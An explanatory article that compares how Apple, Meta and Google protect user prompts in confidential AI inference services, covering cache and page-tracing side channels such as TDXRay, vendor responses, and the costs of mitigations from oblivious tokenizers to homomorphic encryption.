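Nvidia's H100 locks its performance counters in confidential mode, which blocks one way of spying on a mixture-of-experts model. But the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. Meta considers the risk limited because the memory sits inside the chip package, NVLink is very fast, and nobody yet sells equipment to tap it. Data-oblivious code would not help against such a tap, because the tap would expose the data itself as well as the addresses. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can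 encrypt NVLink, and Google Cloud uses them to host Apple's PCC.

### What the services promise

Apple goes furthest in limiting what the host can observe. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC, which had run only on Apple's own chips, would also run in Google's data centres on Intel processors with TDX. Apple says it does not "rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop side-channel attacks by privileged software. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted system, and outside researchers can inspect that system's software.

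TDXRay runs as a kernel module on the host. If users' devices accept only machines with published host software, an operator cannot load such a module unnoticed. The tokenizer may still leak, but the operator can no longer observe the leak from the host. The protection fails if an attacker exploits a flaw in the approved host software. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

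Meta does not trust the host, so side channels remain a concern. Its guide says that software can "in some cases" be immune to them, and describes three measures that reduce what an observer can learn:

- The inference server keeps no KV cache after a request ends, which prevents later requests from revealing a shared prefix.
- The system hides the size of the traffic to models that classify messages, because that size could reveal the classification.
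- GPU utilisation, temperature and power readings leave the TEE only at a time resolution that Meta considers safe.

The guide does not describe any padding for the replies. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries, concluded that any practical implementation carries some unavoidable risk of traffic analysis.

Meta's system also deliberately sends some text out of the TEE. When the model needs current information, it can send up to five search queries of up to 100 characters each, in plaintext, to Meta's ordinary servers. Users can turn this off, but if they leave it on, Meta may receive up to 500 characters derived from a prompt without using a side channel.

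Google handles requests in CPU enclaves and runs the model on its own AI chips (TPUs) in a hardened system that it describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the design done for Google, reports a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The side channel could identify a user under particular conditions. Google replied that the traffic of many users adds enough noise to prevent this. That may be true when the relay is busy, but the argument puts no limit on the leak when traffic is light.

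The review left out the AMD platform that Google's CPU enclaves run on. These enclaves also contain safety filters that check every reply. Even if the TPUs leaked nothing, a filter that branched on a reply's text could expose that text to the host.

### What anonymous routing adds

All three services pass requests through a relay so that the company doing the computation does not see the user's IP address, although some of Meta's features later connect directly. This makes it hard for an attacker to steer a chosen person's requests to a machine the attacker is tracing. If machines are chosen at random and the attacker can trace 1% of them, the attacker sees about 1% of that person's requests. Anonymity helps much less if the prompt contains the user's name and address, as the customer profiles in the TDXRay tests did.

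*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined how Apple's devices use PCC. It confirmed that the devices follow the published protocol but found gaps on the server side. Tokens meant for a single request worked two to five times, and the servers skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's public source code.

These gaps did not expose any prompts, but they show that a running service can differ from its published code. Checking a promise of data-oblivious execution would therefore also require testing the deployed software.

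### Responses to TDXRay

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about TDXRay in November 2025. Neither their paper nor their project page lists any replies.

Intel responded publicly in April 2026 by referring developers to its programming guidance and announced no hardware change. Its response to T-Time, an earlier timing attack on TDX, had been similar. According to *T-time attack analysis*, Intel told the researchers "no further actions required", while the maintainers of the affected libraries issued fixes. In May 2026, AMD also recommended constant-time algorithms.

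Apple's decision to verify host software addresses the access that TDXRay needs, but neither Apple's announcement nor Meta's guide mentions the attack. Meta uses AMD processors, on which TDXRay's Intel-specific techniques do not work, although AMD also excludes this class of attack from its protections. Google employs several of TDXRay's authors. According to sysdesign-wiki, Google cited the attack in a May 2026 post as a reason to combine TEEs with cryptography when gathering statistics from users' devices. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI changed anything.

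How chipmakers and cloud companies respond to a flaw depends on whether it breaks a promise they have made. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported flaws in TDX firmware that could let a malicious host decrypt a guest's memory. Google had already updated its servers, and most customers did not need to do anything. But with TDXRay, every developer has to find and fix the leaks in their own software.

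Hornetz and colleagues propose hardware changes that would help all developers at once. Two of TDXRay's four techniques work because the cache cannot hold the same physical address under two encryption keys. If the host reads a guest's address with the wrong key, it gets only zeros, but the delay reveals whether the guest's copy was in the cache. Labelling each cache line with its key would let both copies coexist and remove this signal. TDXRay also uses page-blocking functions that exist to support swapping and moving virtual machines, and Intel could let guests disable them. Neither change would stop Prime+Probe, which relies only on competition for cache space.

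### The cost of the TEE itself

Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 4–8% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs, because most of it came from encrypted transfers and launching work on the GPU. The table compares this loss with the overhead of making parts of a model oblivious. The figures come from different models and machines, so they show only rough proportions.

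| Protection | Setting | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode | Llama 2 7B on an H100 | 4–8% less throughput |
| Oblivious tokenizer (OTRO) | Server at full load | Up to 2% less throughput |
| Deep hash embedding | GPT-2 on a CPU, one request | 3.4% more prefill time |
| Oblivious argmax | GPT-2 on a CPU | Under 0.4% of generation time |
| Reply length rounded up to a power of two | Estimate | About 33% more decode steps |
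| Running every expert | gpt-oss-20b | 8 times the expert arithmetic |

Hiding which tokens a prompt contains can therefore reduce throughput less than the TEE does, although OTRO roughly doubled the time to first token for prompts of 2,000 words. Hiding the length of the reply adds several times as much overhead as the TEE.

Chrapek and colleagues also compared rental prices. With small batches, a confidential H100 was up to twice as expensive per token as a CPU with TDX, and the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. They consider CPU TEEs more secure because the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted. The GPU is probably more secure for access patterns, because it hides the model's lookups if the host cannot observe addresses inside it, while a CPU exposes each lookup unless the software protects it.

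### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Multi-party computation instead splits the data among several servers, none of which learns anything unless enough of them collude. For example, a user's device can pick a random vector x₁, set x₂ = x − x₁ in modular arithmetic, and send one part to each of two servers. If both servers know the weight matrix W, they can use

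Wx = Wx₁ + Wx₂

Each server multiplies its own part, and the device adds the results. ReLU and softmax do not split this way, so the servers have to exchange messages to compute them.

Both methods are oblivious by construction, because a server cannot branch on a value it cannot see. It evaluates the same fixed circuit for every input, so it cannot take the shortcuts that make ordinary inference fast. An embedding lookup becomes a multiplication by the whole table, and a mixture-of-experts model has to run every expert or pad the experts' loads.

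During text generation, the server also cannot detect the end token. The user's device can decrypt each token and signal the server when to stop, but this reveals the reply's length. Otherwise, the server has to keep generating tokens up to a fixed limit.

Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times. At that rate, a model that normally takes 20 milliseconds per token would take 200 seconds, and a 400-token reply would take about 22 hours. Anderson and colleagues judge both methods impractical for AI inference for the foreseeable future.

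Specialised protocols can be much faster. Yang and Liu's encrypted model of DNA sequences took only about five times as long as an unprotected version, but the user's device did part of the work, and the test did not involve generating a long reply one token at a time.

Homomorphic encryption protects the data even from someone who can probe the server's chips, a guarantee that no current TEE provides. However, it does not by itself prove that the server ran the right model, whereas a TEE can attest to what software it is running.

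### Dedicated machines and monitoring

A customer who rents a whole machine doesn't share caches, batches or queues with other customers, but the operator still controls the host and can trace the customer's memory accesses. The customer also pays for idle time, so a machine used 10% of the time costs ten times as much per token as one kept fully busy.

Running the model on the customer's own premises also removes the outside operator. The user's phone or laptop may be enough for small models. Dittmar and colleagues found that macOS 15.4 proofread and rewrote text on the device but used Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for summaries, and had no setting to keep all requests local.

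A customer who has to use someone else's machine can at least watch for tracing. TDX lets a virtual machine read its own performance counters, and TDXRay causes unusually many page faults and cache misses. The attacker's search for the tokenizer's entries should be especially noticeable, since it took six hours and made inference about ten times slower. But the attacker can finish the search before the first victim sends a prompt, so an alarm would have to stop the service before the search ends.

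### Noise with a limit on the leak

Random delays and dummy accesses make an attack harder, but an attacker can often average them out. Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn. *SNPeek*, a framework that traces programs on AMD SEV-SNP machines, includes mitigations inspired by it. A noisy program satisfies the definition if, for any two inputs x and x′ that it should make hard to distinguish, and any set A of traces,

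Pr[T(x) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(x′) ∈ A] + δ

Here ε limits how much the trace can shift the odds between x and x′, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

In the medical service example, replies have 120 tokens for a negative result and 140 for a positive one. To achieve ε = 1, the server can draw the number of dummy tokens from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20. It cannot add a negative number of tokens, so the average must be high enough that negative draws almost never occur. An average of about 260 dummy tokens gives a δ of roughly three in a million.

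One reply then changes the odds between the two results by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7, apart from that small chance of failure. These limits multiply across replies, so after ten replies that depend on the same result, the factor could reach e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. A service therefore has to limit how often it answers questions about the same secret, or add more noise to each reply.

In this case, rounding both replies up to 256 tokens would hide the difference completely with about half as many dummy tokens. Noise is more useful when lengths vary continuously, because any fixed boundary will separate some pairs of similar replies.

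### Full obliviousness or the worst leaks first?

The best argument for full obliviousness is that the same text passes through many stages. The tokenizer, embedding table, experts, safety filters and detokenizer can each reveal it. If S is the secret and Oᵢ is what an observer sees at stage i, then

I(S; O₁, …, Oₙ) ≥ maxᵢ I(S; Oᵢ)

If one stage of inference is unprotected, the host can still learn everything that stage reveals. Nuriyev and Kulp recovered over 90% of tokens from expert choices alone, so an oblivious tokenizer achieves little if the host can see which experts the model uses. Operators can also store traces and analyse them years later with better software, but if the code's trace does not depend on the text, new ways of analysing that trace will not reveal the text.

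The argument for protecting against only the worst leaks is that leaks differ greatly in how much they reveal and how much performance is lost by hiding them. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 100-token prompt can leak up to 1,700 bits through the tokenizer, and OTRO hides nearly all of this while reducing throughput by at most 2%. Rounding reply lengths up to powers of two reduces the most that a length can reveal from 12 bits to 3.7, but adds about a third to the decoding work. If customers are active only 10% of the time, a server that gives each one a fixed slot can take on about 82% fewer customers than a shared server, because the slots sit idle the rest of the time.

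Other security work can also be more urgent than making inference data-oblivious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Processing's attestation, which did not include a fresh value from the user's device. An attacker who extracted a TEE's keys once, for instance through a side channel, could have impersonated that TEE indefinitely. Meta has since added the fresh value, which limits the damage from any future key theft with almost no overhead.

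For most services, it makes sense to protect every stage that handles the text and accept a small, known leak through reply length. Most of the remedies for text add little overhead, and leaving one stage unprotected wastes much of the effort spent on the others. The main exception is a mixture-of-experts model on a CPU, where running every expert can add more overhead than all the other measures combined. A service that gives yes-or-no answers about a diagnosis also needs to make both answers the same length.
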